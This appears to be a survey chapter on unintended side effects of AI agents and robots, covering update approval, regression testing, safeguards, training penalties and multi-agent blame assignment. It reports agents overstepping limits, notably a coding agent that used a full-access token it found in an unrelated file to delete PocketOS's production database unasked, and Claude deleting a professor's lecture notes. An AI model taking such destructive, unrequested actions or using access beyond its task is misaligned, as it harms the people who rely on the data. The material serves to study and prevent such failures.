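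Such a fix is quick and easy to reverse, but it is part of the agent program rather than the model, so a company that runs the same model in its own software doesn't automatically get it. The agent program can make a large difference. In the tests of unclear requests, for example, it greatly changed how often one model asked questions. Instructions work only as far as the model follows them.

Waymo's robotaxis show how hard it can be to confirm a fix. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, "recall" being the legal term for a software update that the cars had already received by 17 November. The school district reported further violations after that date, and in January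 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

Passing a stopped school bus is a safety matter, so the survey's rule would have called for suspension. Waymo kept its cars in service while it worked on the software. The school district had asked for a partial restriction that would keep the cars away from schools while buses were loading and unloading, but the company declined. That restriction would have taken effect immediately and needed little testing, whereas nobody could be sure the new software worked until the cars had encountered more stopped buses.

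### Approving changes before anyone makes them

If every update to an approved system needed approval, companies would have a reason to leave known faults in place, but if no update did, a company could get one system approved and sell another. Two sets of rules are meant to settle in advance which changes need a new review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. Its guidance for devices that use AI, issued in December 2024, asks for three things:

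- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, testing and release;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised a manufacturer's plan for changing its software, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of images. A change that goes beyond the plan may need its own application.

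The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3, a change to a system already in use is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a high-risk system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. These provisions will have limited practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

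The FDA and the AI Act have similar rules but differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before authorising the device. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own plans.

Both approaches suit planned improvements, such as support for a new scanner, better than side effects, which are usually unforeseen. A plan can still set out how a system may respond to a side effect. For example, a robot maker could specify in advance that its product may learn penalties from its owner, up to a slack of 15%, but may not alter its collision avoidance. The regulator would then approve the limits on learning without knowing what the robot will learn.

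### Testing the change instead of the whole system

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* observes that systems that let agents improve from experience typically check an update only after making it, if at all. The usual checks are a test on held-out tasks, a trial run alongside the live system, or human review.

A developer who wants to avoid repeating a full evaluation needs a reason to believe that most of the old results still apply. The strongest reason is that the change can't affect them. For a protective sheet that leaves the robot's plan identical, there is a proof of this under stated assumptions. Withdrawing a permission usually needs less testing than granting one. Showing that a stored lesson or new weights won't affect old results is much harder, because they can influence jobs that seem unrelated.

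Where there is no such argument, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same jobs and compare the results. Suppose that in 2,000 replayed jobs, 30 have a side effect only with the old version and 12 only with the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the update has probably helped. The 12 new cases still need attention. Some may be due to chance, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, where an unchanged agent failed almost a tenth of the tasks it usually solved. Running the old version twice shows how many differences to expect from chance alone. If the remaining cases all involve shared calendars, the developer has found a new fault that would not have been visible from the totals.

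The replayed jobs should include the situation that prompted the change, variations on it, and ordinary work that the agent already did well. The variations are necessary because an agent may fix only the original failure, as Zhao and colleagues' agents often did. The comparison also has to measure the right things. OpenAI tested GPT-4o extensively, but more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the model's flattery.

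After that, the developer can release the change to a small share of users and keep the old version ready to restore. This limits the damage only if someone is looking for it. Austin's school buses had cameras that could record Waymo's mistakes even when Waymo missed them, but few people affected by an office agent have anything comparable.

Small changes can also add up. If a developer accepts any update that raises the rate of side effects by less than 0.1 percentage points, ten updates could raise it from 1% to almost 2% without failing a check. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full evaluation, as well as with the one it replaces. When the difference from the fully evaluated version reaches the permitted limit, the developer has to repeat the full evaluation.

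## Can limits on action prevent the damage, and can it be undone?

A developer can also reduce the damage from side effects without improving the agent, by limiting what it can do and keeping copies of what it might destroy. Software engineers used such safeguards long before AI agents existed, because people also delete things by mistake.

Suppose a user asks an office agent to delete last year's 200 draft invoices. The agent writes a command to delete every file with "invoice" and "2025" in its name, but 5,000 final invoices also have both in their names.

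| Safeguard | What happens to the request | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can delete files only in the drafts folder, so the final invoices survive | The final invoices are in the same folder |
| Separate test system | The agent works on a copy of the files, and a person sees that too many have gone | The agent can also reach the real files, or nobody inspects the copy |
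| Trial run | The command lists 5,200 files without deleting any | Nobody compares the list with the request |
| Confirmation request | The agent asks first, and the user refuses | The question mentions only "old drafts", or the user approves without reading it |
| Snapshot | The user restores the final invoices from a copy made that morning | The copy is out of date, or the command deleted it too |
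| Reversible transaction | The system hides the files but keeps them for 48 hours, so the user can cancel the deletion | Nobody notices in time |

A database transaction groups several changes so that they take effect together or not at all, and the user can cancel the whole group before it is final. Delayed deletion gives files similar protection. Snapshots and delays can help even when nobody foresaw the mistake, but somebody has to notice it.

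Some of these safeguards rely on the agent's own description of what its command will do. If the agent mistakenly describes the command as deleting 200 drafts, a sensible user will approve it. The file count therefore has to come from the file system. Adding a second safeguard with the same weakness helps less than it seems to. Suppose a preview and a confirmation request each catch 80% of wrong deletions. If they fail independently, 4% of wrong deletions get past both, but if both repeat the agent's description, they may miss the same cases and let up to 20% through.

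### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes, when it found that some login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used a token, which works like a password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to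 everything in the account. The agent deleted the production data with a single command, in nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still charging them.

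Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing this and describes the recovery as apparently complete. News reports such as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* drew on Crane's post. This case is better documented than the deletion of 48,000 files through Windows junctions because Railway also published its own account, which agrees with Crane's about the token and the command.

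PocketOS and Railway already had most of the safeguards in the table, but each had a gap.

- PocketOS had a separate test system, but the token worked outside it.
- The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them.
- Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API, the route that software uses, deleted volumes immediately.
- Railway offered narrower tokens, according to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, but the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

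Crane and Railway disagree about some of this. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, and quoted a statement in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replied that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That fits the events, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of an instruction that didn't state its scope. A clearer instruction might not have helped, though, since the agent decided on its own to delete. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent had guessed.

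People could make the same mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes data immediately and permanently. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

### What happens if the instructions say to ask?

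Adding a rule to an agent's instructions takes less work than rebuilding the tools around it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests two such rules, neither enforced by software, on 115 of its office tasks. These are all 45 ambiguous tasks and 70 clear ones in which the target belongs to a series or thread, or has related items in another tool. The confirmation rule requires the agent to stop and ask before it makes a change that is visible outside the workspace or changes an item that the user did not name. The preview rule requires it to list all its planned changes before making any.

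| Model | Rule | Unauthorised change | Unauthorised change visible outside | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18.3% | 12.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Confirmation | 5.2% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Preview | 13.0% | 6.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 25.2% | 15.7% | 93.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Confirmation | 12.2% | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Preview | 20.0% | 9.6% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | None | 24.3% | 14.8% | 97.4% |
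| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Confirmation | 7.0% | 1.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Preview | 13.0% | 7.0% | 95.7% |

Across the three models, the confirmation rule led to 50 fewer runs with an unauthorised change and 50 fewer that met their goal. The preview rule appears to offer a better trade-off, with reductions of 25 and 15 respectively, although its effect on unauthorised changes was statistically significant only for Qwen.

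The percentages understate how often the confirmation rule kept agents from finishing clear tasks. Ambiguous tasks automatically count as successes, so all the losses come from the 70 clear tasks, where GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 93% to 66%. But nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. In an office, the user could say yes and the agent would probably finish, so many of these failures would only be interruptions.

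If the rule prompted as many questions in ordinary office work, which has fewer traps, each question would prevent fewer side effects.

Even with the confirmation rule, agents made unauthorised changes in 5% to 12% of runs. Crane concludes from his own case that such instructions are only advice, and that the software that carries out commands has to enforce the limits.

Ji and colleagues propose safeguards at three levels, though they haven't tested them.

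- Developers could train the model to ask when the target or scope is unclear, and to be more careful with irreversible actions.
- The surrounding software could give the agent a tool for asking questions, require confirmation in a fixed format for broad or irreversible actions, and reject an empty final message.
- The operating system could intercept dangerous operations, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and block them or ask a person.

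One advantage of the operating system proposal over the other two is that it doesn't rely on the agent to recognise danger. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents refused 0.5% of requests involving a contained system and 1.0% of those involving a shared one, where a mistake would spread. An operating system could also check where a file really is, so it might have stopped the script that followed the junctions. It would have been less able to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took place on another company's servers.

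### Users approve 93% of requests

Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. Too many requests make users inattentive, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic presents its "auto mode", which asks less often, as a response to this problem.

A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would cause harm. A careful user might refuse all 10, plus 60 harmless ones for other reasons, while a careless user might approve all 10 and refuse 70 harmless ones. Both approve 93% of requests, but only the careful user prevents any harm. To measure attention, a company could occasionally insert a request that the user should refuse, as long as approving it has no effect.

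Other evidence that people stop checking is mostly anecdotal. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who says people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". The article also describes how Claude Code erased the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website, including a database with years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had made the automation mix up real systems with ones that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

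Approval requests can also take up a lot of time. If an agent performs 500 actions a day and the user spends five seconds approving each one, approvals take about 42 minutes. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, which supports the argument for more autonomy. A system that requested approval only for those would make four requests a day, and the user could spend a minute on each and still save 38 minutes.

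It is hard to pick the right four. Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the system, and Railway's 48-hour delay shows that it can even depend on the route taken to the same data. The agent is poorly placed to judge this, but the makers of each tool know more and could label every command with whether it can be reversed and for how long.

### Penalising the harmful step during training

Developers can also train an agent to take fewer harmful steps, so that the other safeguards have fewer to block. Training often rewards only the outcome. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If every attempt has the same outcome, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

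Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug and succeeds each time, but once it also deletes a folder it should have left alone. Without a penalty for the deletion, all four attempts score 1, so training treats the harmful success like the clean ones. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so training makes the three clean attempts more likely and the harmful one less likely. The penalty has the same effect if all four attempts fail and one of them deletes the folder.

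*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes the harmful action itself instead of the whole attempt. A fixed program checks each action against a set of rules and also gives the model a small reward for doing what a rule requires, such as checking a condition before acting. The method scales these signals separately from the reward for the outcome, so that the rarer signal still affects training.

The test used TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into an isolated computer. The model was small, with 4 billion parameters, and the results are averages over five training runs.

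| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

Harmful actions fell by more than 80%, and not because the agent did less. Li and Shi describe the success rates as equal because the difference is well within the variation between training runs. But five runs are too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points, which would matter a lot for a model that completes only about one task in eight. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on a highly capable model.

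In simpler simulations of system administration and customer service, models trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Models trained with the full method rarely broke one and still completed most tasks. When Li and Shi trained a model on the penalty alone, its success rate fell to zero in every run, because a model that does nothing never receives a penalty.

The method also needs a program that can recognise harm. This is fairly easy when a command drops a whole database, harder when a custom script follows a link into somebody's live files, and harder still when a correctly formatted email goes to the wrong person. People had to write the rules by hand, so the method offers no direct protection against side effects that nobody thought of.

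### A professor's notes and a copy out of reach

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his entire current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. This happened on 4 November, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* (Говорит Москва) reports that Baude was at lunch and came back to a message in which Claude admitted the mistake. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (Tom's Hardware) quotes Claude as writing, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

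Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps earlier versions of files. Cross says this worked because Claude could not reach the version history. A synced second copy would have been less useful, because syncing also copies deletions.

Letting the agent edit files but not delete them might have prevented the loss, since renumbering pages shouldn't require deleting anything. But an agent that can edit a file can also empty it, so Baude would still have needed the old versions. A confirmation request would have made the agent wait until he returned from lunch, but that delay would have mattered much less than losing a year of notes.

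By contrast, the script that deleted 48,000 files also damaged the developer's version history. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, which destroyed months of work and left the show unable to air.

These incidents show that the location of a copy matters, but news reports can't show how often recovery works.

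### What restoring the data leaves unrepaired

Recovering all the data doesn't undo everything that followed from losing it. PocketOS had its database back by Monday, but the rental firms had already spent a weekend without it. Any bookings they took in the meantime were in a different version of the database, so somebody would have had to merge the two versions.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy legitimate work. If an agent deletes ten files at 11 a.m. and somebody notices at 5 p.m., restoring a snapshot from 9 a.m. would erase everyone else's changes since then. Restoring only the ten files avoids this, but requires a record of what the agent deleted. Logs of every change, like those in SABench's simulated office, would therefore also be useful in real accounts.

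A system can hold outgoing messages for a minute so that the sender can cancel them, but after that the sender can only apologise or send a correction. Undo therefore cannot fix a large share of side effects, because half of the SABench runs with an unauthorised change affected something visible outside the workspace. The confirmation rule reduced these external changes the most, from 12.2% of runs to none for GPT-5.4. The sample is small, and the paper treats some of its comparisons of external changes as exploratory, but the result suggests that systems should ask for confirmation before sending messages and rely on undo for changes to files.

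People and agents can also be wrong about whether a change is reversible. The PocketOS agent treated a deletion as safe when it was not. The Replit agent made the opposite mistake when it said a rollback would not work. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy before Railway found the recent data. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may also be incomplete, so a company should practise recovery before giving an agent access.

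### How much freedom should an agent have?

Tight limits can lead people to give an agent too much access. An agent that keeps failing because it lacks permission is annoying, and the quickest fix is to give it a token with full access. Narrow permissions are more likely to last if they are also the easiest to set up, and Abdelwahab concedes that they were not the easiest at Railway.

Ji and colleagues consider full autonomy reasonable when a job affects one limited object, such as a single branch of code, and recommend keeping a person involved when it affects shared systems. Their results make the advice on limited objects seem too permissive, because agents often exceeded their permitted scope even in the safer areas. Agents should stay within scope more often when the user names the exact object. When the user doesn't, autonomy seems reasonable only if the user can reverse the change.

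Another option is to give the agent a place to work where damage doesn't matter. Prisma, which makes database software, advises agents to create a temporary database for each task that needs one. The agent may wipe that database freely but must ask a person before deleting data anywhere else. This reduces the number of approval requests while keeping the important ones.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that the latest version of Prisma also removes the command that resets a whole database. Removing a command works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. At PocketOS, the agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by sending a request directly to the API.

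Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a fixed set of tools with short-lived access. An agent can still do damage with a fixed set of tools, because one that is allowed to cancel meetings can cancel the wrong one. The agents in SABench had a fixed set of tools and still made unauthorised changes, so Abdelwahab's claim that Railway's approach makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

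A sensible arrangement for the draft invoices would let the agent move files into a recoverable bin without asking, but require the user's approval to empty it. If the agent also moved 5,000 final invoices, the user would have until the bin was emptied to notice. The right delay before emptying it depends on how often somebody looks at the invoices. A delay of 48 hours is enough for a database that customers use every day, but not for records that an accountant opens once a year.

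## What changes when several agents cause a side effect together?

Limiting what each agent may do can fail to prevent damage that agents cause in combination. Suppose two office agents are tidying the same file storage. Each finds the same two copies of a contract and deletes one after checking that the other exists. If they delete different copies at the same time, no copy is left, even though each agent followed a sensible rule.

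Several robots can together cause a side effect that none of them would cause alone. Suppose a warehouse corridor is 2 metres wide and each robot carries a shelf 1 metre wide. One robot leaves room for a person to pass, but two side by side block the corridor. A tester who tries each robot alone will miss this side effect.

Learning a penalty from feedback doesn't solve this either if each robot learns separately. Suppose the penalty is 10 when two robots meet in a corridor and block it, and a robot meets another there on a fifth of its trips. If its description of the world leaves out other robots, it learns an average penalty of 2 per trip. It may then take a detour when the corridor is empty, and it has no extra reason to take one when the corridor is occupied. It also can't tell how much of the penalty its own actions caused.

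### Dividing a joint penalty

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use a central program to divide the joint penalty among the robots. The method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task as if it were alone.
2. The central program calculates the joint penalty for all the plans together. To do this it needs a model of the side effects, which either comes from its designers or is learned from people's feedback.
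3. If the penalty is too high, the program takes each robot in turn and calculates how low the joint penalty could have been if only that robot's contribution had been different. It converts the answers into individual penalties.
4. Some or all of the robots plan again, putting the task first and the individual penalty second.

In the warehouse, the third step changes a robot's load and leaves everything else as it was. Let *R* be the actual joint penalty, *R*<sub>*i*</sub> the lowest joint penalty possible with a different load for robot *i*, and *R*<sub>max</sub> the highest joint penalty possible anywhere. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the blame *B*<sub>*i*</sub> is

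*b*<sub>*i*</sub> = ½ (*R*<sub>max</sub> + *R* − *R*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R* · *b*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ (sum of *b* over all robots)

Suppose robots A and B block the corridor with their shelves and receive the maximum joint penalty of 10. If A had used a small crate instead of its shelf, the penalty would have been 2. B's best alternative is only slightly narrower than its shelf and would have reduced the penalty to 8.

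| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual joint penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest joint penalty with a different load | 2 | 8 |
| *b* | ½ (10 + 8) = 9 | ½ (10 + 2) = 6 |
| Individual penalty | 10 × 9 ÷ 15 = 6 | 10 × 6 ÷ 15 = 4 |

A robot may have no choice about which shelf it carries, so it will often respond by taking another route. If a detour takes one extra step and the slack allows it, A can go around and leave the corridor to B. If both robots replan, both may take the detour, which wastes a step. This is one reason to replan only the robots with the most blame.

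The individual penalties lose some information, because A receives the penalty of 6 whenever it carries a large shelf through the corridor, even if B is in another building. Taken literally, the formula also penalizes robots whose loads made no difference. A third robot of this kind would have a *b* of 5, so it would receive 2.5 of the 10 points.

The term that causes this, *R*<sub>max</sub>, is useful when more robots share the corridor. Suppose three robots carry large shelves and any two would block the way. Changing one robot's load makes no difference, because the other two still block the corridor, so a method that counts only this difference would assign no penalty to any of them. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula gives each robot a third of the penalty.

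### How well blame assignment works

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in three simulated settings: the warehouse, a kitchen where robots should keep food away from rubbish bins, and a seabed where robots carrying chemical samples can damage coral if several come close to it. They compared it with ignoring side effects and with two other ways of assigning penalties. One, called difference reward, uses only the change that a single robot could have made. The other adapts the method from *Be Considerate* to several robots acting at once.

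When half of the robots replanned, blame assignment consistently led to lower penalties than these alternatives. Some side effects remained even when every robot replanned, because completing the task took priority over avoiding them. With 100 robots, the basic method took about 4 minutes for the seabed, 12 minutes for the warehouse and nearly three and a half hours for the kitchen.

The researchers also ran the seabed task with two real wheeled robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. This test used a version of blame assignment that also learned to predict penalties for situations outside the original plans.

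| Method | Share of states with a side effect |
|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Adapted *Be Considerate* | 46.8% |
| Blame assignment with learned predictions | 10.3% |

This is a large improvement, but the test was small, with only two robots on one map. In all the experiments, the researchers also wrote the penalty function themselves, so the central program never had to infer what people objected to.

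### Letting the robots coordinate

Robots can also leave the joint penalty undivided and choose their actions together. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, by Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, combines two older techniques to do this. Q-learning estimates by trial and error the reward each action will lead to. Distributed constraint optimisation lets agents that affect each other exchange messages to find a good combination of actions.

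Each robot first rules out actions that would reduce its performance on its own task by more than its slack allows. Each group of neighbouring robots shares a table of how bad each combination of actions is, and the robots exchange messages to choose the best combination from the actions that remain. A robot can therefore use the corridor when it is empty and avoid it when another robot is there, which a fixed individual penalty can't achieve. But the robots have to keep communicating while they work.

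In one simulation, robots pushed boxes in adjoining areas and made a loud noise if neighbours pushed at the same time. In another, painting robots could crowd a narrow corridor. Coordination removed up to 90% of the side effects. The best result came from a test with seven box-pushing robots, which used an average of 36% of their slack, compared with 3% to 7% in tests with four to six robots.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried splitting each joint penalty equally among the agents, without communication between them. This removed fewer side effects and could distribute the work very unevenly. In the test with four robots, one used 21.6% of its slack and the others used at most 3.5%.

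Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that distributed constraint optimisation becomes impractical for large problems. Choudhury and colleagues report tests with at most seven robots, and assume that only small groups interact and that somebody has already mapped which robots affect each other. Coordination seems better for a few robots that often meet, and blame assignment seems better for a large fleet whose robots can't constantly exchange messages.

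### Tracing a failure in a team of language models

When a team of language-model agents fails, developers often have only a long record of messages to examine. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which was a single agent with several components. Experts labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. An AI agent then searched the records and tried to identify the same component and step.

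| What the investigating agent had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record and correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full record without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Correct answer, but only the outputs from the record | 54% | 17% |

Finding the right component is easier than finding the right step, because an investigator who picks the wrong step can still name the right component. These figures come from failed tasks, so they don't show how well the method would trace a side effect in a run that succeeded.

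The correct label for the agent at fault depends on a convention. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns the fault to the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) instead uses labels for the earliest error that caused the failure, which could point to the agent that invented the fact.

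Side effects are harder to trace when several agents cause them together. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) had the agents in a team investigate their own failures, discuss them and vote on who was responsible. In a simulated clinic, the full procedure identified a single planted fault in 68% of cases with the best model. When the researchers planted two or five faults at once, it identified exactly the right set in 29% of cases. The researchers also told the procedure how many faults to name, which nobody would know after a real incident.

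The agents did better without the discussion. With the same model, their success rate across all the clinic cases was 63% when they assessed the record and voted independently, and 42% when they followed the full procedure. In a simulated trading firm, letting agents read each other's assessments before voting lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points for two of the three models. Many agents had noticed the same odd but harmless data feed, and after reading the assessments they blamed the analyst who used it.

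Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, question whether an investigator should look for a single culprit. They replay an incident with some commands changed and grade each agent's responsibility, roughly as one divided by the number of commands that would have to change together to prevent the harm. Changing either deletion would have saved the contract, so each agent's grade is 1. If either of two commands would have caused the harm alone, both would have to change, and each agent's grade would be ½. The grades need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a fixed total.

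In Du and Chen's tests with teams of agents solving maths problems, 138 of 145 failures had two causes: an agent that made an error and an agent that should have caught it when combining the answers. The proportion is so high partly because the researchers had made catching errors the second agent's duty. They therefore report whether an agent broke a duty separately from whether it caused the harm. This keeps an agent that followed its rules from being blamed, but the verdict then depends on who wrote the rules.

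In simulated accidents where no agent was at fault, language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none", while Du and Chen's method named nobody. But the method's advantage depends on being able to replay the incident. On an existing set of records that could not be replayed, a simplified version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41% to 51% for model judges.

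### When one fix causes another problem

Finding every contributor doesn't guarantee a good fix. If both robots leave the blocked corridor for the same alternative, they may block that one instead. Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge that penalties based on the original plans don't account for side effects of the new ones. Recalculating the penalties after every change would take a lot of computing, so they train a model to predict penalties for situations outside the original plans.

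Fixing one agent's side effect can also cause a different kind of side effect through another agent. Suppose customers complain about too many automatic notices, so a company tells its calendar agent to stop sending them. Its email agent had relied on those notices to tell people about changed meetings, so people now arrive at the old time. Each agent might pass its own tests, because the fault is in how the email agent depended on the calendar agent.

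Saisubramanian and colleagues raise this problem for systems such as self-driving cars, whose components can each have side effects. They suggest testing how an impact penalty for one component affects the others. This requires knowing how the components work together, which is difficult if another company supplies one and keeps its workings secret. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of fixes. Ten fixes form 45 pairs, and testing every pair could still miss a problem that occurs only when three fixes are combined.

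### Complaints about something the agent couldn't see

A robot may receive a complaint without knowing what situation it was in. Suppose a robot carrying a shelf can't see around a corner and estimates a 30% chance that another robot is in the corridor, in which case the two would block it. It enters, and somebody complains. If people complain on 90% of trips when the corridor is blocked and on 10% of other trips, perhaps about noise, the chance that the other robot was there rises from 30% to 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79%.

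This calculation assumes that the robot already knows how often people object to each situation, but it is still trying to learn that. It has to combine conflicting feedback on situations that look the same to it. Suppose it makes ten trips with the same 30% estimate and receives a penalty of 10 on three of them.

| How the robot combines the feedback | Learned penalty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
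| Average | 3 | It accepts a short detour |
| Worst case | 10 | It avoids the corridor even though it is usually clear |
| Majority | 0 | It keeps blocking the corridor |

Unlike a single robot, a team can share positions, so the robot already in the corridor could report that it is there. The complaint would then refer to a known situation. But sharing positions won't help if the missing fact is that a person is waiting at the far end, where no robot can detect them.

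### Agents that belong to different owners

The methods of Rustagi and Saisubramanian and of Choudhury and colleagues assume that all the robots cooperate to reduce the joint penalty. The methods also need a model or simulator of the side effects, and accurate feedback on what the group did. These assumptions are plausible in one company's warehouse, but less so on a pavement shared by two delivery firms.

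| Assumption | What can go wrong with different owners |
|---|---|
| Every agent helps to reduce the joint penalty | Each owner wants the other's robot to take the detour |
| The planners have a model or simulator of the joint effects | Firms may keep their software and routes secret |
| Joint feedback is reliable | A pedestrian may complain to one firm, or to neither |

Suppose two firms each have a robot blocking a pavement. A detour costs either firm 3, and the city charges each firm 5 if both robots stay. If one robot takes the detour, its owner pays 3 and the other firm pays nothing. The total cost is lowest when only one robot takes the detour, but each firm would prefer it to be the other's. If the city charges nothing and the only person harmed is a pedestrian, neither firm has a financial reason to move its robot.

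Dividing the blame by formula could make this worse. In the warehouse example, robot A received more blame because it had a better alternative. That makes sense when one company owns both robots, since the more flexible one should usually give way. But if A had a separate owner, that owner could reduce A's share by removing the small crate from its options. Without a useful alternative, A's penalty would fall from 6 to about 4.5, and B's would rise from 4 to about 5.5.

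A rule imposed from outside can help even if the agents have no common goal. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports tests of language-model agents with separate tasks and no shared reward. A penalty for harming an absent team reduced the harmful share of the favours agents did for each other from 43.9% to 24.1%. If the agents had several owners, someone would need authority over all of those owners to impose such a penalty.

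The owners would also need a record they all trust. Du and Chen point out that after an accident, a machine's maker, the software provider and the factory operator all have reasons to blame each other. They propose that agents sign every message and that all parties hold a copy of a record nobody can secretly alter. This would make it hard for a firm to rewrite what happened, but the record would miss any influence that isn't sent as a message, such as when two robots on a pavement, which may never exchange messages, react to each other's movements.
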